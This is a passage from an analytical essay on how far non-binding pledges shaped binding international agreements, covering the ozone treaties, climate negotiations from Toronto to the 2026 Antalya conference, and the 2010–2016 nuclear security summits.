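This result looks excellent by the fourth yardstick, whether binding rules follow, but the declaration had no depth for several important governments, which had already decided to do what they promised. The British minister Virginia Bottomley told Parliament that Helsinki had endorsed an earlier call by the European Community (Hansard, 1989). In March, President George H. W. Bush had backed the same date, provided that safe substitutes were available. At the meeting, Finland's president said that his country would phase out CFCs by 1998, according to UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

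The London decisions had other causes. The protocol already required its members to reassess their cuts in 1990, so they would have discussed a phase-out even without the Helsinki declaration. The science had also changed. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, praised the declaration in his speech at Helsinki, but he attributed the speed of events to recent scientific evidence and public alarm (Tolba 1989).

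The Helsinki declaration probably did help by getting many more governments, including some outside the protocol, to accept the same date, which gave negotiators in London a shared starting point. It helped less with funding, where governments' interests conflicted. The United States agreed in Helsinki to seek funding mechanisms, yet it opposed a new fund until a few weeks before the London meeting. On this evidence, the London meeting would probably have produced a phase-out date near 2000 even without the declaration, perhaps after harder bargaining.

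In London in 1990, a group of governments that included Australia and Austria issued another non-binding declaration. They stated their "firm determination" to end CFCs by 1997, three years before the new binding date (UNEP, 1990). In 1992 the treaty's members moved the binding date for industrialised countries to 1996. The declaration may have made that easier, but an expert assessment in 1991 had also concluded that a quicker phase-out was possible.

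### How the protocol kept its members and tightened its limits

From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to those countries or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Countries outside the protocol could avoid these bans by showing that they met its limits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves 4 by staying outside the treaty but would lose 10 if all its trading partners for these goods were members. If members account for a share m of that trade, the country loses 10m, so it does better to join once m is above 0.4. Each country that joins raises m for the rest. The threat of trade restrictions is therefore weak while membership is small and strong once the largest markets have joined, as the United States and the European Community had from the start. Governments could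 have restricted trade without a treaty, but the restrictions would have been harder to defend under international trade rules.

The trade limits worked less well on China and India, which had large home markets and expected demand for refrigerators to grow. Both stayed out in 1987. In London, governments set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching from CFCs. They gave it $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments still pay into the fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

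Scheduled reviews give members a regular occasion to tighten the limits. At least every four years, panels of scientists and technical experts report on the ozone layer and the available substitutes, and members then reconsider the controls. Members can speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Few treaties let members tighten their duties so easily, and a government that accepted the modest cuts of 1987 also accepted this procedure.

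The market made all of this easier. A few companies manufactured most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter, so governments could count what left the factories instead of inspecting millions of refrigerators. The protocol defines each country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. In 1987, substitutes for many uses were not yet ready in commercial quantities. DuPont had dropped its research on them around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, when regulation began to look likely. A company with a substitute to sell can profit from a rule that closes the market for the old product.

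The protocol met four of the five conditions for a durable promise well: few essential parties, affordable compliance, repeated meetings with deadlines, and leverage over outsiders. It met the fifth, observable behaviour, less completely. Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check these against the amount of each chemical in the air. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon after the cheating was exposed, but by then it had lasted about five years. A similar gap between reports and measurements exists today for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. In November 2026 members encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis, but could not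 agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

### Production cuts and recovery

The protocol now has 198 parties, including every country in the world. By the Ozone Secretariat's count, they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue (reported in World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

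Single years are a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole over Antarctica as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years and attributed its size to unusual weather. A NASA-affiliated scientist estimated that the 2026 hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached around the year 2000.

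A greater threat to recovery comes from emissions that countries can produce while complying fully with the protocol. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they expected only about 0.5 per cent to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a *Nature Communications* study which found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. The study estimates that, at current rates, these leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. That implies recovery by about 2066 without the leaks, much later than the WMO's date of 2040 for most of the world, so the length of the delay is more informative than the final date.

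In 2016, members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to HFCs. These gases warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. A non-binding statement had again preceded the binding step. Presidents Obama and Xi announced in 2013 that they would work together on HFCs, though multilateral talks had been going on since 2009. The amendment requires industrialised countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 parties have ratified it and that almost all have met their first targets. World consumption of HFCs had been growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year before the amendment. Production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

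### Diplomacy, incentives or science

Benedick gives most of the credit to diplomacy. In an essay in *Environmental Diplomacy* (1999), a conference volume from the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies, he calls the protocol the first agreement to require worldwide preventive action before any environmental harm had occurred. He writes that the threats were then still largely unproven theory. If that is right, the evidence alone could not have forced an agreement, and American leadership, Tolba's efforts at UNEP and the informal workshops must have made a difference. Benedick took part in the events, so he knows them unusually well but also has a reason to rate negotiators highly. He also understates what people could already see. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, although its cause was still in dispute when governments met in Montreal.

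The economist Scott Barrett emphasises incentives in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, so it had little temptation to cheat. For countries with less to gain, Barrett credits the treaty's design. Trade limits turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a coordination game, and the fund paid countries that would otherwise have lost.

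In 1997, two other economists, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, extended the argument about incentives. They found that many countries had reduced their CFC emissions before the protocol required any cut, in a pattern that matched what each would have chosen for itself. They suggested that the protocol may have been largely symbolic in those years. This is the same selection effect, but in a binding treaty. The objection is weaker for the later phase-outs, which went far beyond those early reductions and covered many poorer countries.

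Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits the ozone agreements mainly to scientific and technical assessment. Scientists had been publishing worrying results since 1974, but these led to no agreement because each side could pick the studies it liked. Parson argues that the large international assessment of 1985 made this harder by establishing what most experts accepted. After 1987, panels that included industry engineers kept finding that companies could replace CFCs faster than anyone had promised, and governments tightened the limits in response.

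These accounts partly explain different things. Parson's account best fits the timing, both in 1986, when DuPont cited the models, and after the report of March 1988. Barrett's account better explains why reluctant countries joined and stayed. Benedick's is most convincing on the months between Vienna and Montreal, when the science was still open to dispute and nobody yet faced a trade ban.

Benedick's account is also the most favourable to non-binding texts, because it centres on the resolution and the workshops that followed. In Barrett's account, such texts matter only if they lead to a treaty with similar trade limits and payments. The 1977 plan has some value in Parson's account, because governments used it to organise research that later assessments could draw on. But the first international limit on CFCs came ten years after the plan.

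## Climate conferences before and after Paris 2015

In 1988, less than a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, scientists and officials met in Toronto to discuss limits on the gases that warm the climate. Negotiators later copied the protocol's design, but their problem was much harder than ozone because nearly every business and household burns fossil fuels or buys electricity generated from them. Since 1988, governments have tried declarations, binding targets, and a treaty under which each country sets its own targets. Many countries have therefore made both binding and non-binding promises about the same gases.

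| Year | Text | Binding? | Promise on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Toronto conference statement | No | A recommended 20 per cent cut in world carbon dioxide by 2005 |
| 1989 | Noordwijk Declaration | No | Industrialised countries to stabilise carbon dioxide, with no agreed date |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Yes, except its target | Industrialised countries aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000 |
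| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Yes, including its targets | Industrialised countries cut about 5 per cent below 1990 by 2008–12 |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | No | Each country states its own target or actions for 2020 |
| 2010 | Cancún Agreements | No | The same pledges, now under the convention |
| 2011 | Durban Platform | No | None; a mandate to negotiate a new agreement by 2015 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Yes, except its national targets | Each country sets a new target every five years |

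### From Toronto to Kyoto

More than 300 scientists, officials and others from 46 countries attended the Toronto conference, but they had no power to commit their governments. They recommended cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below the 1988 level by 2005. Instead, emissions from fossil fuels had risen by about a third by that year. No single government had to explain the failure because the target applied to the world as a whole.

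In November 1989 ministers from more than sixty countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The Dutch hosts wanted industrialised countries to promise to stabilise their emissions by 2000. The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and Britain would not accept a firm date, so the declaration gives 2000 only as the view of "many" industrialised nations. These countries had already decided to phase out CFCs before governments endorsed that goal in Helsinki six months earlier, but they had not decided to stabilise emissions by 2000, and the declaration did not change their minds.

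The date reappeared in the UN climate convention of 1992, a binding treaty with a non-binding target. Industrialised countries accepted only an "aim" of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. Daniel Bodansky, a law professor who coordinated climate policy at the US State Department from 1999 to 2001, writes in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016) that the target's legal status was perhaps the hardest issue in the negotiations. The industrialised countries met the aim as a group because emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed along with its heavy industry, but American emissions rose by more than 10 per cent.

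At the convention's first conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate a protocol with emission targets for industrialised countries, but left open whether the targets would be legally binding. The next year, a large majority called for binding targets in the Geneva Ministerial Declaration, and the Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997. The Geneva declaration's demand therefore quickly became part of a treaty, although talks on the protocol were already under way and ministers only had to settle whether the targets would bind.

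### What binding targets achieved

The Kyoto Protocol had stricter enforcement than most environmental treaties. A country that exceeded its emissions limit could buy allowances from other members or pay for cuts in developing countries. If it was still over the limit, it had to make up the difference plus a 30 per cent penalty in the next period and could no longer sell allowances.

The United States was never bound by the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions without new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol had no such commitments, and Perlo describes the domestic backlash over China's exemption. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. When it entered into force in 2005, its limits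 covered only about a quarter of world emissions.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 the government gave notice of withdrawal, saying that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars in allowances. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the period its target covered. Canada faced no penalty, because the penalties applied only to members. It had a reason to leave because the target was legally binding, and could have missed a non-binding one and stayed.

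In 2016 Igor Shishlov and two colleagues found that all 36 countries that remained and took full part had complied, nine of them with the help of allowances or credits from abroad. Perlo's statement that many countries fell short is true only of their domestic emissions. But much of the surplus came from former communist countries whose emissions had fallen before the protocol was negotiated, and the recession of 2008 and 2009 helped others. As Downs and colleagues would expect, a good compliance record is weak evidence of depth.

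The targets probably caused some cuts. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that countries with Kyoto targets emitted about 7 per cent less at home than they otherwise would have. Their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods, did not fall. When governments negotiated a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, Japan and Russia declined to take part. Ratification was so slow that this round did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

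### How Copenhagen led to Paris

By the mid-2000s few countries would accept further Kyoto-style limits, so governments opened a second set of talks that included the United States and the large developing countries. Many people expected a treaty at Copenhagen in December 2009. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, on the last evening. A few other governments, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord rather than adopt it.

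The Copenhagen Accord had two blank appendices for countries to fill in by 31 January 2010. Industrialised countries would list their 2020 targets in one, and developing countries would list their planned actions in the other, without negotiating them. IISD (2010), a Canadian research institute, reported UNEP's calculation that fully delivering these pledges would achieve 60 per cent of the cuts needed to keep warming below 2°C. But the appendices included the United States, China and India, none of which had an emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol.

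Governments brought these pledges into the convention at Cancún in 2010 through a conference decision that had no legal force. Bodansky observes that many people celebrated this outcome, although the accord had bitterly disappointed them a year earlier. By then, they had lowered their expectations to what governments could agree on.

The European Union and the small island states still wanted a treaty, while India wanted to allow for something weaker. At Durban in 2011, after more than 36 hours of overtime, governments agreed to produce "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" by 2015. The last option had no accepted meaning, so each side could claim to have won. Unlike the Berlin decision that led to Kyoto, the Durban mandate applied to all countries and did not settle what the agreement would contain.

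Negotiators then worked on the faults of the Copenhagen model. In 2013 they began to call the national targets "contributions", a word that left their legal status undecided. In 2014 they set out what information a target should contain, because some of the Copenhagen pledges had been too vague to understand. That November, a joint announcement by the United States and China included a compromise on how duties should reflect national circumstances. More than 180 countries had submitted targets by the time the Paris conference opened. Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, calls the result a middle way between Kyoto and Copenhagen. It keeps Copenhagen's self-set targets but puts them in a treaty with detailed rules for reporting and review.

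The Copenhagen Accord's contribution is easy to exaggerate, because the largest emitters had opposed Kyoto-style limits before 2009 and would probably have insisted on setting their own targets in any later treaty. The accord did give negotiators a working example of self-set targets and several years to see its flaws.

### Which parts of the Paris Agreement bind

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but many of its provisions create no legal duty. The main example is countries' targets, officially called nationally determined contributions.

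| Subject | What a government must do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| National target | Submit one, and a new one every five years | Achieve it |
| Domestic policy | Pursue measures that aim at the target's objectives | Adopt any particular measure |
| Reporting | Publish its emissions and the information needed to track progress | Report on the effects of climate change |
| Finance (developed countries) | Support developing countries and report on it every two years | Give any fixed amount |

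Countries are also expected, but not obliged, to make each new target go further than the last. Technical experts and other governments review each country's progress. Every five years, beginning in 2023, all parties examine their collective progress in a "global stocktake" before setting new targets. A 12-member committee helps countries with compliance problems but cannot punish them.

The European Union wanted to legally oblige governments to "implement" their targets, which is slightly weaker than obliging them to achieve them, but the United States refused. Its negotiators argued that legal force might lead governments to stay out or promise less. They also needed an agreement that President Obama could accept without a Senate vote. On the last day they found that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The organisers treated the word as an error and changed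 it to "should".

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice interpreted these duties more strictly than many governments had. In a non-binding advisory opinion, the judges said that governments must take due care to set targets that could together hold warming to 1.5°C, and to pursue measures capable of achieving those targets. A country that makes a serious effort but misses its target has still not broken the treaty.

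### Whether governments kept their pledges for 2020

The deadline for the Copenhagen and Cancún pledges has passed, so researchers can compare the pledges with emissions. In late 2020, most G20 economies were on course to meet their pledges, according to *Global emissions trends and G20 status and outlook*, a chapter by Kuramochi, den Elzen and colleagues (2020) in UNEP's annual report. They projected that Australia, Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa and the European Union with Britain would do so even without the pandemic. Canada, Mexico and South Korea were likely to miss their pledges, and Indonesia was uncertain. The pandemic changed the projected outcome only for the United States.

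The United States appears to have met its pledge to cut emissions to 17 per cent below the 2005 level only because of the pandemic. Rhodium Group's *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2020* put emissions at 21.5 per cent below the 2005 level, after a fall of 10.3 per cent in 2020 alone. Rhodium Group estimated that without the pandemic, emissions would have fallen by only about 3 per cent that year. That would have left them roughly 15 per cent below the 2005 level, narrowly short of the pledge.

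The European Union met its target before the pandemic. It had promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels, and the European Environment Agency reports that they were already down 26 per cent in 2019. But the EU had written the 20 per cent target into law in the spring of 2009, months before Copenhagen. China promised to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels, and announced that it had done so three years early. Its total emissions still grew by about 2.4 per cent a year during the 2010s. Neither case is good evidence that the promise changed what the EU or China did.

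The later study *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* (Eskander and colleagues, 2024) reached a less favourable result. It examined carbon dioxide emissions in 34 countries and found that 12 had missed their targets. Another seven met their targets at home, but their imports raised emissions elsewhere. The remaining 15 were clear successes, including Germany, Britain and the United States. Four of these, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, had inherited inefficient industries that they were replacing anyway, according to University College London's *Most countries are struggling to meet climate pledges from 2009* (2024).

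The two assessments measured somewhat different things and differ on Japan and Australia, which Eskander and colleagues count as failures. Kuramochi and colleagues included all greenhouse gases and accepted Australia's method of adding up emissions from 2013 to 2020, although the Australian government expected to miss the target for 2020 alone. Japan had replaced its original pledge with a much weaker one in 2013, after the Fukushima nuclear accident. A government that sets its own target can also lower it, and may then be counted as having kept its promise.

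Recessions also make the results harder to interpret. American emissions fell by 6.3 per cent in 2009, the year of the Copenhagen conference, so a government that measured its cut from 2005 had already made part of it when it signed. A study of 45 wealthy and large economies found that emissions had peaked in 28 of them, and in 26 of those the peak came just before or during an economic crisis. Almost all of these countries later returned to economic growth, which suggests that emissions stayed down more because of changes in how they produced and used energy than because of lost output. Climate policy could have caused those changes, but so could cheap natural gas or the decline of old industries.

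Canada allows a rough comparison of binding and non-binding targets. It left the Kyoto Protocol before it had to answer for missing its binding target, then missed its non-binding target for 2020. Making the Kyoto target binding seems to have affected Canada's membership more than its emissions.

Developed countries also promised at Copenhagen to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that amount in 2022.

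### The Paris system in December 2026

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but progress has stalled. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national policies, puts warming in 2100 at 2.7°C under current policies, down from the group's figure of about 3.6°C at the time of the Paris conference. UNEP's latest estimate for current policies is 2.8°C, and it now describes a breach of 1.5°C as unavoidable, according to the summary reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP also says that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts and that there is evidence climate policies reduce emissions.

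Climate Action Tracker projects 2.6°C of warming if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035, only 0.1°C less than under current policies. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that UNEP's figure for national commitments is also 2.6°C. The targets are so weak that making them binding would achieve little, even if every government complied. Long-term promises, such as reaching net zero emissions, would lower the projection to 2.1°C, but they fall due decades from now, after the leaders who made them have left office.

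One of the Paris Agreement's binding duties is to submit new targets on time. The most recent targets, for 2035, were due nine to twelve months before the conference of November 2025, a timetable that Bodansky had described in 2016 as legally binding once the treaty entered into force. Just over a dozen of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline. By October 2026 about two thirds of countries had submitted new targets, which UNEP estimates would cut world emissions by 11 to 15 per cent from 2025 to 2035. Keeping the temporary breach of 1.5°C as small as possible would require a cut of 45 per cent.

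The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the treaty did not allow members to give notice during its first three years and then required another year's wait. The exit took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined under President Biden three months later. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 convention, which requires a year's notice too, so the country was still a party to it in December 2026. The agreement's status as a treaty delayed the first exit by more than three years but did not prevent either one.

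The November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the deadlock to a small group of countries that blocked any language on fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung instead blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out.

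Governments at the conference still agreed on 36 agenda items, by its presidency's count, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. About 80 countries also endorsed a separate target of getting 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. But governments could not agree on guidance for future national targets and postponed it to the next conference. The pact would not have been legally binding, but governments evidently saw some value in it, since they kept the conference running two days late over its wording.

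### Did pledges build the regime or delay it?

Defenders of the pledges argue that they brought in more countries. Kyoto's limits applied to about a quarter of world emissions, while nearly every country set a target under Paris. Bodansky argues that far fewer countries would have joined the Copenhagen Accord if its pledges had been binding. The reviews and regular meetings have also survived repeated changes of government in Washington. In the defenders' view, non-binding pledges drew in countries that would have refused binding ones, and the treaty then required those countries to report on what they had pledged.

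Perlo counters that it took 21 conferences to produce "a meager pact" whose central promises are not binding. Delay is especially harmful here because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and a new coal plant can run for forty years. World emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher in 2015 than in 1992. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* also warns that non-binding targets may be a serious weakness, though it describes studies comparing hard and soft law as equivocal.

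The critics need to show that governments passed up a binding agreement that the main emitters would have joined. The evidence is mostly against that. The first President Bush would not accept binding targets in 1992, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 to oppose any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and China and India refused binding limits at Copenhagen. Governments also did not rely only on pledges in the two decades before Paris, since they spent more than seven years waiting for a binding treaty, Kyoto, to enter into force. It is harder to rule out that soft targets reduced the pressure on governments to find a different kind of agreement, such as one among fewer countries that imposed trade penalties on the rest.

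Climate talks meet some of the five conditions for a durable promise better than others. Only a few parties are essential, since four emitters (China, the United States, India and the European Union with Britain) produced 55 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in the 2010s, excluding those from land-use change. But the conferences decide by consensus, so a small group can block a text that most of the others want. Governments can observe one another's energy emissions fairly well, but forest emissions much less reliably. Cheap solar and wind power have made compliance more affordable than in 1997. The meetings are regular, though most governments missed the 2025 deadline without penalty.

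Leverage over outsiders is the weakest of the five. The Paris Agreement has no trade bans like the ozone treaty's, and the United States did not value the agreement's benefits enough to stay. The European Union has begun to create some leverage through its own law. Since January 2026 it has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, and it reduces the charge if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home. This gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon whether or not they belong to the Paris Agreement. At Antalya, many developing countries objected to the charge as a unilateral trade measure.

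## The nuclear security summits, 2010 to 2016

While the climate talks were recovering from Copenhagen, the United States was trying out national pledges on nuclear security with a smaller group. Between 2010 and 2016, leaders of about fifty invited countries met four times to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting the materials for a nuclear bomb. They signed joint statements and brought pledges of their own, much as governments and companies later did at the AI summits, but did not try to write a treaty.

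### How the summits worked

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Making either takes large, expensive plants, but a terrorist group that stole enough of either might be able to build a crude bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that one weapon takes about 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by IPFM, an independent group of arms control experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Most of this belongs to military programmes, but during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union also supplied universities and laboratories, including many in allied countries, with research reactors that ran on HEU.

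In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama proposed a summit on nuclear security. Governments had long treated protecting nuclear material as each country's own business. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations, writes in an essay for *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that even after the summits there were no binding international rules or inspections to verify that a country's security worked.

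At each summit the leaders agreed on a communiqué. Every government had to accept the text, so it was general and full of caveats. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes that the summits did not address the security of military material. In 2010 the leaders also endorsed the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, but they did not define "secure". Near the end of that period, Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington advocacy group, said there were still no common standards and no way to hold governments to account.

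Leaders made their more specific promises outside the communiqué. A "house gift" was a pledge by one country, such as shipping out its highly enriched uranium or inviting foreign experts to review its security. A "gift basket" was a joint pledge by a group of countries, for example to guard against theft by employees. A government that disliked a gift basket could stay out of it but could not block it.

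Forty-seven countries attended the first summit, in Washington, and 52 or 53 attended each of the later ones, in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016). Holgate explains that the organisers thought almost 200 leaders would be too many to make progress, and chose a varied group so that other countries would accept the results. Cann noted in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (2012) that one of the main purposes of the Seoul summit was to review the 2010 pledges. At least 49 governments or organisations submitted progress reports at each of the last three summits. But governments had rejected a common reporting form before Seoul, so each chose what to report.

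### Pledges kept and material removed

Counts of the pledges differ widely. The White House (2016) counted more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits and said that governments had carried out over three-quarters of them, though another copy of its fact sheet gives "nearly three-quarters". BASIC (2016), a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, reported that governments had carried out more than 90 per cent of the 2010 pledges within two years. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted over 935 commitments at all four summits. They defined commitments more broadly, and their list for Algeria includes hosting several IAEA meetings. They relied mainly on governments' own progress reports and invited embassies to comment on the drafts.

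Governments therefore have a good record of keeping their pledges, but they chose the pledges themselves and reported on their own progress. These totals also give equal weight to a pledge to hold a workshop and a pledge to give up enough uranium for several bombs.

The removal of highly enriched uranium (HEU) is easier to check. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that gave up their last HEU between December 2010 and August 2017, five of which had never attended a summit.

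| Period | Summit participants | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | None | Serbia (December 2010) |
| 2012 | Mexico and Ukraine (March) | Austria (December) |
| 2013 | Czech Republic (April), Vietnam (July), Hungary (November) | None |
| 2015 | Switzerland (September) | Jamaica and Uzbekistan (September) |
| 2016, to April | Argentina (April) | None |
| After the last summit | Indonesia (August 2016), Poland (September 2016) | Ghana (August 2017) |

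The American government estimated that countries had removed or disposed of more than three tonnes of HEU and plutonium during the summit years. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the world's stock, but by the IAEA's measure it is enough for over a hundred weapons, and much of it came from civilian sites with weaker protection than military stores. Japan made one of the largest contributions. In 2014 it promised to send more than 500 kilograms from one research facility to the United States, and did so within two years. Japan kept about 48 tonnes of separated plutonium, which it intended to use as reactor fuel.

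### How much was already under way

Kutchesfahani and colleagues credit the pledges with speeding up the removal of material, and note that 22 countries still had any in 2018, down from more than 50. Most of that decline came before the summits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 25 such countries in January 2014, after seven had given up all or nearly all of their material in two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014). That implies there were about 32 in early 2012, and Serbia was the only country on the list above that gave up its HEU between the first summit and that date.

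Romania, Taiwan, Libya, Turkey and Chile all gave up their last highly enriched uranium (HEU) in the ten months before the first summit, a faster rate than in the six years that followed. Some may have hurried because a summit was coming, but such shipments take years to arrange. The United States and Russia had agreed in 2004 to return fuel that the Soviet Union had supplied to other countries, and the United States paid for much of the work. Russia took back Poland's last HEU in September 2016, although it had refused to attend the summit that spring.

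Ukraine is better evidence that the summits made a difference. It had resisted giving up its HEU for years, but in Washington in 2010 President Viktor Yanukovych promised to remove all of it before the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. Mexico finished removing its HEU the same month. The United States paid for Ukraine's shipments and helped build a research facility in Kharkiv. Without that money Ukraine might have refused again, so the summit probably influenced when Ukraine acted more than whether it did.

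### The amended convention

The strongest link between the summits and binding law is an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The 1979 convention mainly covers civilian material in transit between countries. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to nuclear facilities and to civilian material used and stored domestically. The amendment could enter into force only after two-thirds of the members ratified it.

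Governments had written the binding text almost five years before the first summit. The leaders could only urge one another to ratify it, which they did repeatedly. The dates in the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2015) make it possible to compare the pace of ratification before and after the summits began.

| Period | New ratifications | Total |
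|---|---|---|
| July 2005 to December 2007 | 13 | 13 |
| 2008 | 9 | 22 |
| 2009 | 11 | 33 |
| January 2010 to the first summit | 2 | 35 |
| Rest of 2010 | 10 | 45 |
| 2011 | 7 | 52 |
| 2012 | 9 | 61 |
| 2013 | 10 | 71 |
| 2014 | 12 | 83 |
| January to mid-September 2015 | 5 | 88 |
| Mid-September 2015 to 8 April 2016 | 14 | 102 |

Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a fivefold increase in the amendment's ratifications between 2009 and 2016, but 13 of the added ratifications came before the first summit. The total slightly less than tripled between that summit and the date the amendment reached its threshold. The annual pace hardly changed, with 11 ratifications in 2009 and between 7 and 12 in each year from 2010 to 2014. A defender of the summits could reply that the keenest governments usually ratify first, so the pace might have slowed without them.

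The total rose by 14 in under seven months around the final summit, about two and a half times the earlier pace. Nicaragua, which had not attended any of the summits, supplied the last ratification needed, and the amendment took effect on 8 May 2016 (the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May*). Kees Nederlof, a Dutch negotiator who also contributed to the 2018 report, sees the timing as a clear sign that the participants helped reach the threshold.

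Participants were also more likely than other countries to ratify. Of the 35 that had not ratified before the first summit, 30 had done so by mid-2018, compared with nearly six in ten of the convention's other members. This is weaker evidence of the summits' influence than it looks, because the organisers had invited many of the countries with nuclear industries, which had more reason to care about nuclear security. The United States ratified only in July 2015, more than five years after it hosted the first summit.

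On this evidence, the summits probably brought the amendment into force a year or more sooner, but did not create it. Its requirements are modest. Nederlof notes that it leaves each state solely responsible for its own security, has no verification measures and excludes military material. Members must tell the IAEA about their laws, but only a small portion had met the same duty under the original convention. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, 138 of the convention's 165 parties had joined the amendment by July 2025.

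### A gift basket that stayed open

The IAEA publishes detailed but non-binding guidance on protecting nuclear material. At The Hague in 2014, 35 countries issued a joint statement promising to follow the guidance and accept regular reviews of their security, as Roth recounts in *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (2024). The IAEA later circulated the statement, still non-binding, to all its members as Information Circular 869, which allowed countries that had not been invited to the summits to sign up. China and India also joined in 2016.

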